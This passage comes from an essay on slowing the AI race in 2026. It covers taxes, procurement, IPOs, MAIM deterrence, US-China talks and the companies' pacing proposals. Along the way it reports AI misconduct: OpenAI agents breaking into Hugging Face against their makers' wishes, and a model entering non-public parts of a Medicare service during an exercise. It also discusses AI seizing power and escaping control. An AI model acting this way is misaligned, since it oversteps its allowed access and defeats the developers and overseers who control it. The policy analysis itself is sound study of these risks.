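A profit tax makes winning less valuable, but with a tax of ordinary size, the same developers would still want to win. In the payoff example with two developers, a tax on the prize would have to exceed about 73 per cent before a developer did better by being careful than by moving fast. There is also little profit to tax at present. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $1.8 billion, a margin of 11 per cent, so even a 50 per cent tax would have taken less than $1 billion from a company with far more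 than that in the bank.

The effect of a profit tax would depend heavily on how profit is defined. SAN reports that Anthropic spends almost as much on research and development as it takes in, while Google spends up to 15 per cent of its revenue. If a developer can deduct research from its taxable profit, it can reduce its tax bill by spending more on the next model, so a tax meant to slow development might encourage it to speed up.

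A tax on compute avoids this problem because it applies whether or not the developer makes a profit. A 10 per cent tax on Anthropic's commitments of $800 billion would come to $80 billion, enough to affect its plans. But unless the tax applied only to large training runs, it would also fall on the everyday use of AI in hospitals and offices. It would give developers another reason to find algorithms that need less compute, which would make thresholds based on operations obsolete even sooner. A tax on new chips would spare companies that had already bought theirs, giving them an advantage over newcomers. A country that adopted a compute tax alone could lose data centres to its neighbours.

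A windfall clause is meant to weaken the strongest incentive to race, the prospect of exceptional profits. A company that adopts one promises in advance to give the public a large share of any profits above some very high level. Companies pay nothing while their profits are ordinary, so they are more likely to agree, but for the same reason the clause has little effect on a company racing merely to survive. A company close to the threshold might also move profits into subsidiaries or spend them before they counted.

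Sharing between rivals has a stronger effect, because it raises the loser's payoff as well as lowering the winner's. In the same example, each developer would have to give the other about 37 per cent of its share of the prize, half the rate that the tax required. But this arrangement would look a lot like a cartel, and competition law might forbid it. It would also leave out any new company that had nothing to share. Neither kind of sharing would have much effect on a founder who wants the power or fame of building the first superhuman system more than the money.

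### The government as a customer

Governments that buy AI could refuse to buy any model that hasn't had an independent safety review. A developer that skipped the review to release sooner would lose those sales. Unlike a tax, this rule doesn't require an estimate of how much developers gain by releasing sooner, and officials can often change purchasing rules faster than a legislature can pass a law.

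In the largest procurement dispute of 2026, the US government instead used its purchasing power against Anthropic, which had refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defence department labelled it a supply-chain risk. Nolan recounts that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

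The dispute concerned how the government could use models rather than how fast the company built them. Still, it shows that a government can use its purchasing power to punish companies for setting safety limits as well as to reward them. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Yet investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion in November, which suggests that federal sales alone may not be enough to make a leading developer change its behavior.

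Review requirements can favour established suppliers, because a large company can spread the cost of a review over many contracts. A government could reduce this advantage by paying for the review or by letting one review count for every agency. It would also have to apply the review requirement to its armed forces, which may be the customers most eager to have a capability before anyone else.

### Did costlier capital slow development?

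In September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year. "Given everything happening with safety," he told Fortune, it would be "an ill-advised moment" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The decision could reduce one kind of pressure, since a private company doesn't have to satisfy the stock market every quarter. Altman made much the same point when he said he was happy to do the safety work "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

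Safety may not have been the real reason for delaying the IPO. In June, before the Hugging Face hack, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) said that OpenAI might wait until 2027 and that Altman was reportedly holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. But by September OpenAI was reportedly in talks to raise private money at a valuation of at least $1.2 trillion (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic eyes IPO despite AI safety warnings*), so price alone no longer explains the delay very well. OpenAI did change its plan, but the cause remains unverified. The delay also did little to restrict OpenAI's funds if private investors were willing to supply them.

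Anthropic's timetable is no better evidence that safety concerns changed a company's IPO plans. *Anthropic delays IPO launch* (Reuters, 2026) reported a delay until at least mid-October, but this report came days before the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning that set off the September alarm about AI safety. After he resigned, people familiar with the plans still expected a listing in 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (Primack, 2026).

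The autumn fall in AI shares was a harder test of whether expensive capital slows development. The Next Web reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5 per cent on 5 November alone. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that less than two weeks later Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and sold more of them than it had intended. Anthropic (2026) states that it sold about 956 million of the shares itself, worth roughly $79 billion at that price before fees.

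Earlier reports had mentioned a valuation of $2 trillion, but the offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. To raise $79 billion, it sold about 5.3 per cent of the company instead of the roughly 4.0 per cent it would have sold at the higher valuation. If the fall in the market explains the whole difference in valuation, costlier capital reduced the existing owners' share by a further 1.3 percentage points, but Anthropic still raised the money.

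The fall would have done much more harm to a company that had not yet raised its money, so it more likely changed which companies could afford to compete. Fewer competitors might make an agreement easier to reach, but the remaining companies would be the ones closest to building dangerous systems.

A longer slump could have more effect, but only if developers respond to expensive capital by building less. Even with the proceeds of the offering, Anthropic's cash would cover only about a quarter of its compute commitments, so it will need more capital or much more revenue. If capital becomes scarce, the company may try to earn the revenue sooner by releasing models faster.

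### The "Race to the Top"

Employees and customers can also push a developer toward responsible practices without any new law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's responsible practices push its rivals to adopt them. When someone joins Anthropic because of a certain practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

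A company has reason to copy a rival's practice when the staff and customers it would gain outweigh the drawbacks. Publishing test results is a small burden, so the Race to the Top may work well there. A company that slows down, however, gives up its lead, and a few new recruits are unlikely to make up for that. The Race to the Top will therefore probably spread precautions that companies can add without losing speed, but do much less to slow development.

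Events in 2026 roughly fit this pattern. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and the White House accord later promoted similar steps across the industry. But as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will pace its development only if the whole industry does. Axios reported that the employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition likewise urged Washington to back an international framework, which suggests they did not expect pressure on their own employers to be enough.

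It is also hard to tell whether rivals copied Anthropic. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) points out that similar safety frameworks at several companies could have come from shared regulatory pressure. Better evidence of copying would be a rival that lost recruits because it lacked an expensive practice, then adopted it before any law was in prospect. Amodei's account of conversations with candidates is relevant, but the strategy it supports is his own.

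Anthropic delayed training a new frontier model for more than a month to improve its safeguards against model theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company disclosed this in its prospectus, where a false statement could lead to legal liability, so the claim deserves more trust than a similar one in a blog post. But the model is among the company's most valuable property, so a purely commercial developer might have protected it too.

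Critics object that this strategy works well only if a safety-minded company stays near the front, and that its own progress makes everyone else hurry. Amodei accepts that there is a "real tension" between the greater influence a leading company has over others and the way being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as recursive self-improvement, which the company says it needs to achieve to avoid losing to its rivals. In the same month that Anthropic sold its shares, Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two positions are consistent if he would accept a limit only when it binds everyone. They also mean that, until such a law exists, the company's safety reputation helps it recruit people to do the work he wants the law to limit.

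Coxon joined Anthropic for that reputation. According to The State of AI, he later told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, is less charitable. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she describes the February policy change as Anthropic dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

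How much Anthropic has sped up AI development depends on what would have happened without it. If other companies would have reached the same capabilities within a month or two, Anthropic has added little speed, and even modest improvements in safety could outweigh the harm. If its models have drawn in money and talent that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, the acceleration may be much larger. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but Amodei adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. A company could therefore stay a few months behind the frontier, keep some of its influence over recruits and customers, and give its rivals less reason to hurry.

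## Reducing the pressure between states

A company can stay a few months behind the frontier and keep its customers, but a government may see the same gap as a threat to the country's survival, and it can push its companies forward even when they would rather wait. Taxes, insurance and lawsuits don't reduce that fear.

### Four reasons to hurry

Governments may want advanced AI because they fear falling behind militarily or want economic growth or prestige. They may also believe that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, will gain a permanent advantage over the others. These motives overlap, but they call for different remedies.

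| Motive | What could weaken it | Sign that it is driving policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of military inferiority | Security assurances, crisis communication | Military AI spending jumps after a rival's advance |
| Economic growth | Benefit sharing | The state pays for wide use of AI more than for the largest models |
| Prestige | A visible part in research and rule-making | Officials stress rankings and complain of exclusion |
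| Belief that the first to finish wins for good | Shared evidence of danger, deterrence | Officials accept a high risk of losing control in order to finish first |

The military fear has some basis. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI systems that could take away a country's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack, by locating its submarines or mobile launchers or by making missile defence reliable. A security assurance is a promise not to seek or exploit such an advantage. Two rivals could agree, for example, not to build systems that track each other's submarines.

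Such a promise is weakest for superintelligence, because a country that has it might become so strong that nobody could punish it for breaking its word. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider preventive war particularly plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. Assurances therefore suit ordinary military AI better than superintelligence, unless the weaker side can still retaliate. Crisis communication leaves the reasons for building AI in place, but it makes an accident less likely to start a war.

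A country that mainly wants growth needs reliable access to good models more than it needs to own the best one. Suppose leading is worth 100 to a country and following is worth 60, because the leader might cut off access. Racing can then gain the country 40. A guarantee of access that raised the value of following to 90 would reduce this gain to 10. But if the country thought the leader had only an even chance of keeping the promise, following would be worth 75, and racing could still gain it 25. Benefit sharing therefore depends as much on whether countries trust the leader as on how much the leader offers. Sharing also carries a military risk, since a model that improves a rival's factories may improve its weapons too.

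Prestige is harder to observe. 曾 (Zeng, 2026) reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* that the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive circles when a reporter asked about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. Her objection could reflect a wish for recognition, but it could also reflect a commercial interest in foreign chips and markets. Giving China an equal part in writing the rules would at least be a small concession.

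Evidence of danger can weaken the belief that finishing first means winning, provided it shows that developers can lose control of their systems. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that armed forces want exactly the hazardous abilities that safety tests are meant to catch. A general who learns that a model can disable a power grid might order one, but might be put off by learning that its makers could not stop it. The Hugging Face hack showed both capability and loss of control, because OpenAI's agents broke in skilfully and against the company's wishes. Governments that want to reduce demand should share the details of how control failed, and be more careful with the details of the attack.

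### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterring a state's bid for dominance in AI by threatening to wreck it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They call the strategy mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

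Suppose country A starts a project to reach superintelligence before anyone else. If A loses control of the system, country B is in danger along with everyone else, and if A keeps control, B is at A's mercy. Either way, B has reason to stop the project, and A has less reason to start a project that it expects B to stop. If finishing first would be worth 100 to A, and B had an 80 per cent chance of disabling the project, A's expected gain would fall to 20, before subtracting the project's costs.

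Hendrycks and colleagues set out the possible attacks as a ladder:

1. B spies on the developer's staff, devices and buildings.
2. B secretly steals or corrupts the model, spoils its training or makes chips fail more often.
3. B openly uses cyberattacks against data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. B bombs those sites.
5. B attacks many data centres at once, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

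They think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, so states would need only to recognise the situation and keep it stable, without negotiating a long treaty. They prefer MAIM to a voluntary moratorium, which they consider unenforceable without verification or the threat of force. They also prefer it to an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which China could watch by satellite and would not tolerate.

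This reasoning assumes that B can find the project and recognise what it is in time to act. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a single unknown flaw in a phone or an office messaging program would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But the decisive work might be a new algorithm running on the same computers that serve ordinary customers, which could make it hard to recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that automated research could fit a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, a spy's report that took a month to reach B's leaders would miss what now amounts to ten months of progress.

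The damage also has to last. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet broke many of the machines, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI project may be even harder to set back once training has finished, because A could keep copies of the weights in several places.

A must also be unable to protect itself. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The cost is less of a deterrent now that Anthropic alone has committed roughly $800 billion to compute. The delay is still a serious obstacle because A's rivals would see the construction.

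Finally, A has to believe that B would attack. Rendall and colleagues doubt this for nuclear-armed rivals unless there is clear evidence of runaway progress, and such evidence may arrive too late. The behaviour of American companies also counts against the claim that MAIM already operates. If MAIM were already operating, a developer should hesitate to announce that it is pursuing recursive self-improvement, yet Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this the core of its business plan. China may not yet see such work as a bid for dominance, in which case the two sides have no shared understanding of what would trigger an attack.

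### How a false alarm could start a war

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on what would trigger a response. A missile launch is a distinct event that radar can detect, while an attempt to build superintelligence may look like ordinary research until very late.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that A has begun a project that threatens B. B's intelligence services raise the alarm in 90 per cent of the years when such a project exists and in 10 per cent of the years when it doesn't. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5 per cent, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5 per cent, so about two alarms in three would be false. B might still attack. If the alarm has a 32 per cent chance of being right and an attack would work, attacking looks worthwhile to any leader who thinks domination by A would be more than about three times as bad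 as the resulting conflict.

If inspections or other contacts cut the false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance that an alarm is right rises to 83 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the need for such measures. They recommend that states agree on the steps of the escalation ladder, open their data centres to some scrutiny, distinguish threatening projects from everyday AI services, and build large data centres far from cities. But with all these measures in place, MAIM would resemble the kind of negotiated arrangement it was supposed to make unnecessary.

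Governments may also struggle to tell sabotage from accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the unpredictability of training runs an advantage, since an attack could pass for an ordinary failure. But a nervous government could also blame a rival for an ordinary failure, or for something an AI system did by itself. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, during an internal exercise in June. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, and Australia is an American ally. If a model had entered a Chinese military network in the same way, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether they were under attack.

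The threat of sabotage might still deter an openly declared bid for dominance that depended on one enormous data centre. It is much less effective against gradual progress spread across several companies, which is how AI has developed so far.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. In their reconstruction, the case for racing rests on four beliefs: that AGI could be built soon, that it would let whoever controls it dominate the world, that a country's security depends on who builds it first, and that a rival is racing or soon will be.

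Their first objection holds even if all four beliefs are true. Racing means giving up some safety for speed, and they list five ways this could cause a catastrophe on the scale of 100 million deaths. AI systems could seize power, or people could use obedient ones to seize it. A frightened state could start a preventive war. A series of smaller disruptions could add up to collapse, or people could hand over so many decisions that they gradually lost control. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so a sceptic who dismisses one has little reason to dismiss the others. If racing added an independent 2 per cent chance of each, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10 per cent. A reader who rejected three of the five would still put it at about 4 per cent.

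They then question whether building AGI first would bring complete domination. If it doesn't, a country that comes second can recover, so losing the race is much less frightening.

The most original part of the argument is that a rival's choice to race may depend on one's own. In the payoff table that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to describe the pro-racing view, two countries that both hold back get 3 each, two that both race get 2 each, and a country that races alone gets 4 while the other gets 0. Racing gives a country more whatever its rival does, but the case for racing on this basis assumes that the rival's choice doesn't depend on the country's own. Suppose instead that racing would make the rival certain to race too. Racing then yields 2, while holding back yields 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it doesn't. Holding back is therefore better on average as long as the chance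 that the rival would race regardless is below one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the particular numbers, which only express a ranking. Still, the example shows that the two camps should be arguing about how much one country's restraint would change the other's plans.

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, asks a narrower question in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri leaves aside whether there is an arms race and asks whether removing safety rules would help a country win one. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would, and finds three premises behind that belief.

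One premise is that a lead gained through deregulation would last. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites a gap of 2.7 per cent from a more recent edition of the same index, so the gap seems to have stopped shrinking but hasn't reopened. These figures come from benchmark scores, and a small difference in scores could still matter a great deal if the leader's models were speeding up its research.

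Another premise is that safety rules slow companies down. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. This is a reasonable defence of testing and reporting rules, but not of limits on the pace of development, which work only if they slow companies down.

The last premise is that deregulation makes a country safer. Abiri argues that it would instead expose the country to cyberattacks and disinformation at first, engineered weapons later, and eventually systems that nobody controls. A country that dropped its security rules would itself make its networks and models easier for a rival to attack. This is Abiri's best point, because it doesn't depend on trusting China.

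### The case for staying ahead

Many of the people who decide American policy hold the opposing view, which starts from the possibility that superintelligence would give its owner a lasting advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". An authoritarian government with such an advantage might use AI to watch its whole population, put down any opposition and dominate other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues, who oppose racing, also warn of an unshakable totalitarian regime. Because such a regime might never fall, letting it take the lead could be as irreversible as losing control of AI.

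The American lead is also short. Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about two months behind, so a four-month American pause could let a Chinese company take the lead. A pause might slow Chinese developers too, since they may learn a good deal by studying American models, but no American president could count on that.

Restraint would probably also be uneven between the United States and China. Newspapers, courts and whistleblowers would soon expose a secret American project. China has fewer such checks, and the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme shows that a closed state can secretly break a treaty for years. A democracy that slowed down might not learn for a long time that its rival had kept going.

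Supporters of a lead also think it can make AI safer, because a country that is well ahead of its rival can stop at the most dangerous point without falling behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute two more arguments to this side. The first is that safety researchers may need the most advanced systems, both to study and to help with the research. The second is that if AI can cure diseases and raise incomes, more people will die with each year of delay.

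US officials made a simpler version of this case in September 2026. Qi reports that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said a moratorium would make the country lose its advantage over China. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* that President Trump resisted a slowdown because it would help China catch up. Amodei, who had called for slower progress, said the "toughest dilemma" in the proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

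Much of this case is convincing against one country slowing down alone, but it is weaker against two countries slowing down together, because neither would fall behind the other. The argument that a lead gives a country time for safety work holds only if the leader would really pause to do that work, and a two-month lead allows a pause of about two months.

The remaining disagreement is partly about numbers. Let *r* be the amount by which slowing down unilaterally raises the chance of authoritarian domination, *c* the amount by which it lowers the chance of losing control of AI, and *k* how many times worse losing control would be than domination. Racing is the better choice if *r* is greater than *k* × *c*. If *r* is 10 percentage points and *c* is 4, someone who thinks losing control would be twice as bad should race, and someone who thinks it would be three times as bad should slow down.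 An agreement with the rival makes *r* smaller, so both camps could support one they trusted.

### From dismissal to dialogue

Chinese officials first treated the American debate about slowing down as a trick. On 14 September 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper good AI governance. Experts whom Qi quotes in the state-run newspaper Global Times went further. One of them, Ma Jihua, who follows the telecom industry, said that all the companies "want others to slow down while they keep running". The suspicion had some basis, since Amodei also asked for tighter controls on chips for China when he appealed for slower progress. Chinese readers may have been reminded of the Baruch Plan, in which the side that was ahead proposed terms that would have kept it ahead.

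Within two weeks, the US and Chinese governments were talking. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip controls were not part of the talks. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

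Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington and agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) adds that the countries planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, but that the summit brought no major breakthroughs. By 28 September Beijing was calling the dialogue an "important pathway" (*China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026). This was a real change of tone, but China had agreed only to talk about AI and had not withdrawn its objection to slowing AI development.

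The two sides had different plans for the next meeting, due in November, and only incident reporting was clearly on both lists. Bessent also expected the meeting to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed detailed rules for reporting incidents and called for consequences for countries that failed to report. It also listed a common scale for grading risks and a larger role for China and other countries.

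That channel was still mostly an intention in mid-November. EconoTimes notes that public statements didn't specify who would staff it, which incidents the countries would report, or what either country should do after a warning. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, suggested starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information. This would be a sensible start, because a channel that has never carried a routine message is unlikely to work in an emergency.

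The outcome of the November dialogue is unclear. Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the dialogue as due that month. It suggested that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control but doesn't mention an agreement about military decisions. In 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's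 description is accurate, the new understanding extends that principle to conventional forces, but so far only the American side has described it that way.

### Words, policy and money

Chinese official language about AI became darker in the autumn. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The leadership uses *Qiushi* to tell party officials how it wants them to think, so the essay is better evidence of the leadership's views than a remark at a press conference, though it is still only an essay.

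Trump's tone about the danger changed a good deal over these weeks too, though less steadily, but he continued to oppose binding limits. The Associated Press reported on 14 September that the president had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In October he created a task force on the subject, the Super Intelligence Force, and in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Yet EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

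When officials give up something they value, that is better evidence of a change than a statement, which a government can quickly reverse. Each of these statements has a corresponding action that would support it.

| Statement | Action that would support it |
|---|---|
| Humans will decide on major military action | Both armed forces publish rules that say so and buy equipment that meets them |
| Each side will report serious incidents | Each names an office and a list of incidents, and one side sends an embarrassing report |
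| AI may escape human control | China requires tests of models that its developers use only internally |
| Guardrails are acceptable | Washington gains a legal power to delay an American model |
| AI should not become a race | Either state scales back a frontier project and lets the other confirm it |

By this standard, the United States and China have made little progress. Their 2026 agreements may make a misunderstanding less likely, but none limits what either country may build or how fast. After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips and rented computing three days before Trump and Xi met.

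### Do export controls make China want more AI?

Export controls are meant to limit China's supply of advanced chips, but they could also increase its demand for them. They give China a reason to make its own chips, and they may convince its government that AI is extremely valuable because the US is so determined to withhold it. In Sytsma's framework, the controls would then raise both the value of the capability, *V*, and its cost, *C*.

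The H200, an Nvidia chip that Washington began to license more readily in January 2026, is a partial test. If Chinese companies mainly wanted chips, we would expect them to have ordered many. Bessent instead described "a paucity of orders" while China tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. This suggests that the offer of chips didn't restore China's confidence in American supply. But buyers may have disliked the licence conditions or found it easier to rent computers abroad. Bessent, as a member of the administration, also had reason to present its chip policy as a success.

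The controls are certainly not the only cause of China's wish for chip independence, since it set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first American restrictions on AI chips. The restrictions probably made that wish stronger and more urgent. But wanting independence is different from wanting to reach superintelligence sooner. A country could build chip factories because it fears being cut off and still use most of the chips for manufacturing, hospitals and phones.

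Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes chip controls as one of the main disputes left after three summits in a year. The controls might reduce demand for dangerous systems if China could get them eased by developing AI more safely. At present it can't, because the conditions for an H200 licence don't concern how safely the buyer develops AI. A Chinese developer that tests its models more carefully gets no better access to chips than one that rushes.

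## Agreeing on a pace and verifying it

A Chinese developer that slowed down today would have no assurance that its American rivals were slowing too, and the Americans are in the same position. An agreed limit could reassure both. It restricts the supply of dangerous systems, because developers that comply don't build above the limit, and it weakens the demand for them, because a developer that stops at the limit doesn't fall behind rivals that also stop there. The reassurance lasts only while each party can see what the others are doing.

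The invented example of two developers gives an idea of how quickly they need to detect cheating. Mutual care is worth 48 to each, mutual racing 30, and racing alone 70. Suppose these payoffs build up evenly over a year, and that both developers race as soon as one discovers that the other has cheated. Compared with mutual care, the cheat gains 22 ÷ 12 for each month of secret racing and loses 18 ÷ 12 for each remaining month of open racing. The cheat then comes out ahead only if the racing stays secret for more than about 5.4 months. Rivals therefore have some time to detect a breach, but they need to do so while they can still respond.

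The parties to such an agreement have to choose what to measure, set a limit, check compliance, respond to breaches and decide when to relax the limit. In 2026 the companies discussed what to measure in far more detail than how to respond to a breach.

### What the companies proposed

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatories, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). All of them, including Amodei, worked at companies building frontier models. They asked the US government to help prepare ways to slow automated AI development, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories left open when anyone should use them.

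By September some of them wanted to use the brakes soon. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.) On 12 September, nine days after Bores and colleagues had called for a pacing framework, Amodei proposed three steps:

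1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Current models do show such behaviour. He argues that if pacing gained even a year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, researchers could use the time to reduce the risk greatly. The case for pacing therefore depends on how developers use that time.

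On 30 November Amodei followed the three steps with five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) sets out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A speed limit would prevent recursive self-improvement without human involvement. The last principle would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

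Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal the same day. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier company should make this commitment. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and could pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

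Companies have carried out the parts that one of them can do alone, and governments have done much less.

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has begun working with them; the White House accord encourages something similar; no American law requires them |
| Common limits among companies | None |
| Coordination with China | A planned channel for reporting incidents; no limit on development |
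| Risk assessment from the start of training | State laws cover part of the risk from internal use |
| Compulsory tests, with power to block a model | No such power in the United States |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period |
| Slower progress across the industry | Anthropic has postponed one training run by at least six weeks; OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September |

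Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to prioritize AI. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

### Compute, capability tests and perplexity

No single measure meets every requirement for pacing AI development. A measure has to rise with the danger, resist manipulation and be comparable across companies. If states are to use it, a foreign inspector must also be able to check it.

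Compute is the easiest to check from outside, because chips and electricity leave physical traces. The earlier calculation for GPT-6 Astra showed that a limit on the size of one training run becomes less effective as algorithms improve. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) considers a broader limit on all the compute a company uses to improve its models. This would cover the final run and the thousands of experiments that produce better algorithms.

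Such a limit requires someone to decide what counts as improving capabilities. A company could describe a training run as product development or safety research. Westover and Sheffield would therefore rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress, and they ignore activities that use little compute. Counting everything would be simpler but would also restrict safety research and the service customers already use.

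Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. A test can show that a model helps with a cyberattack, which neither its compute nor its perplexity can show directly. But the tests are getting worse at distinguishing strong models from one another. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR found that the skills used in AI research, which matter most for recursive self-improvement, are becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). A company under a limit would also have a reason to test its models less thoroughly.

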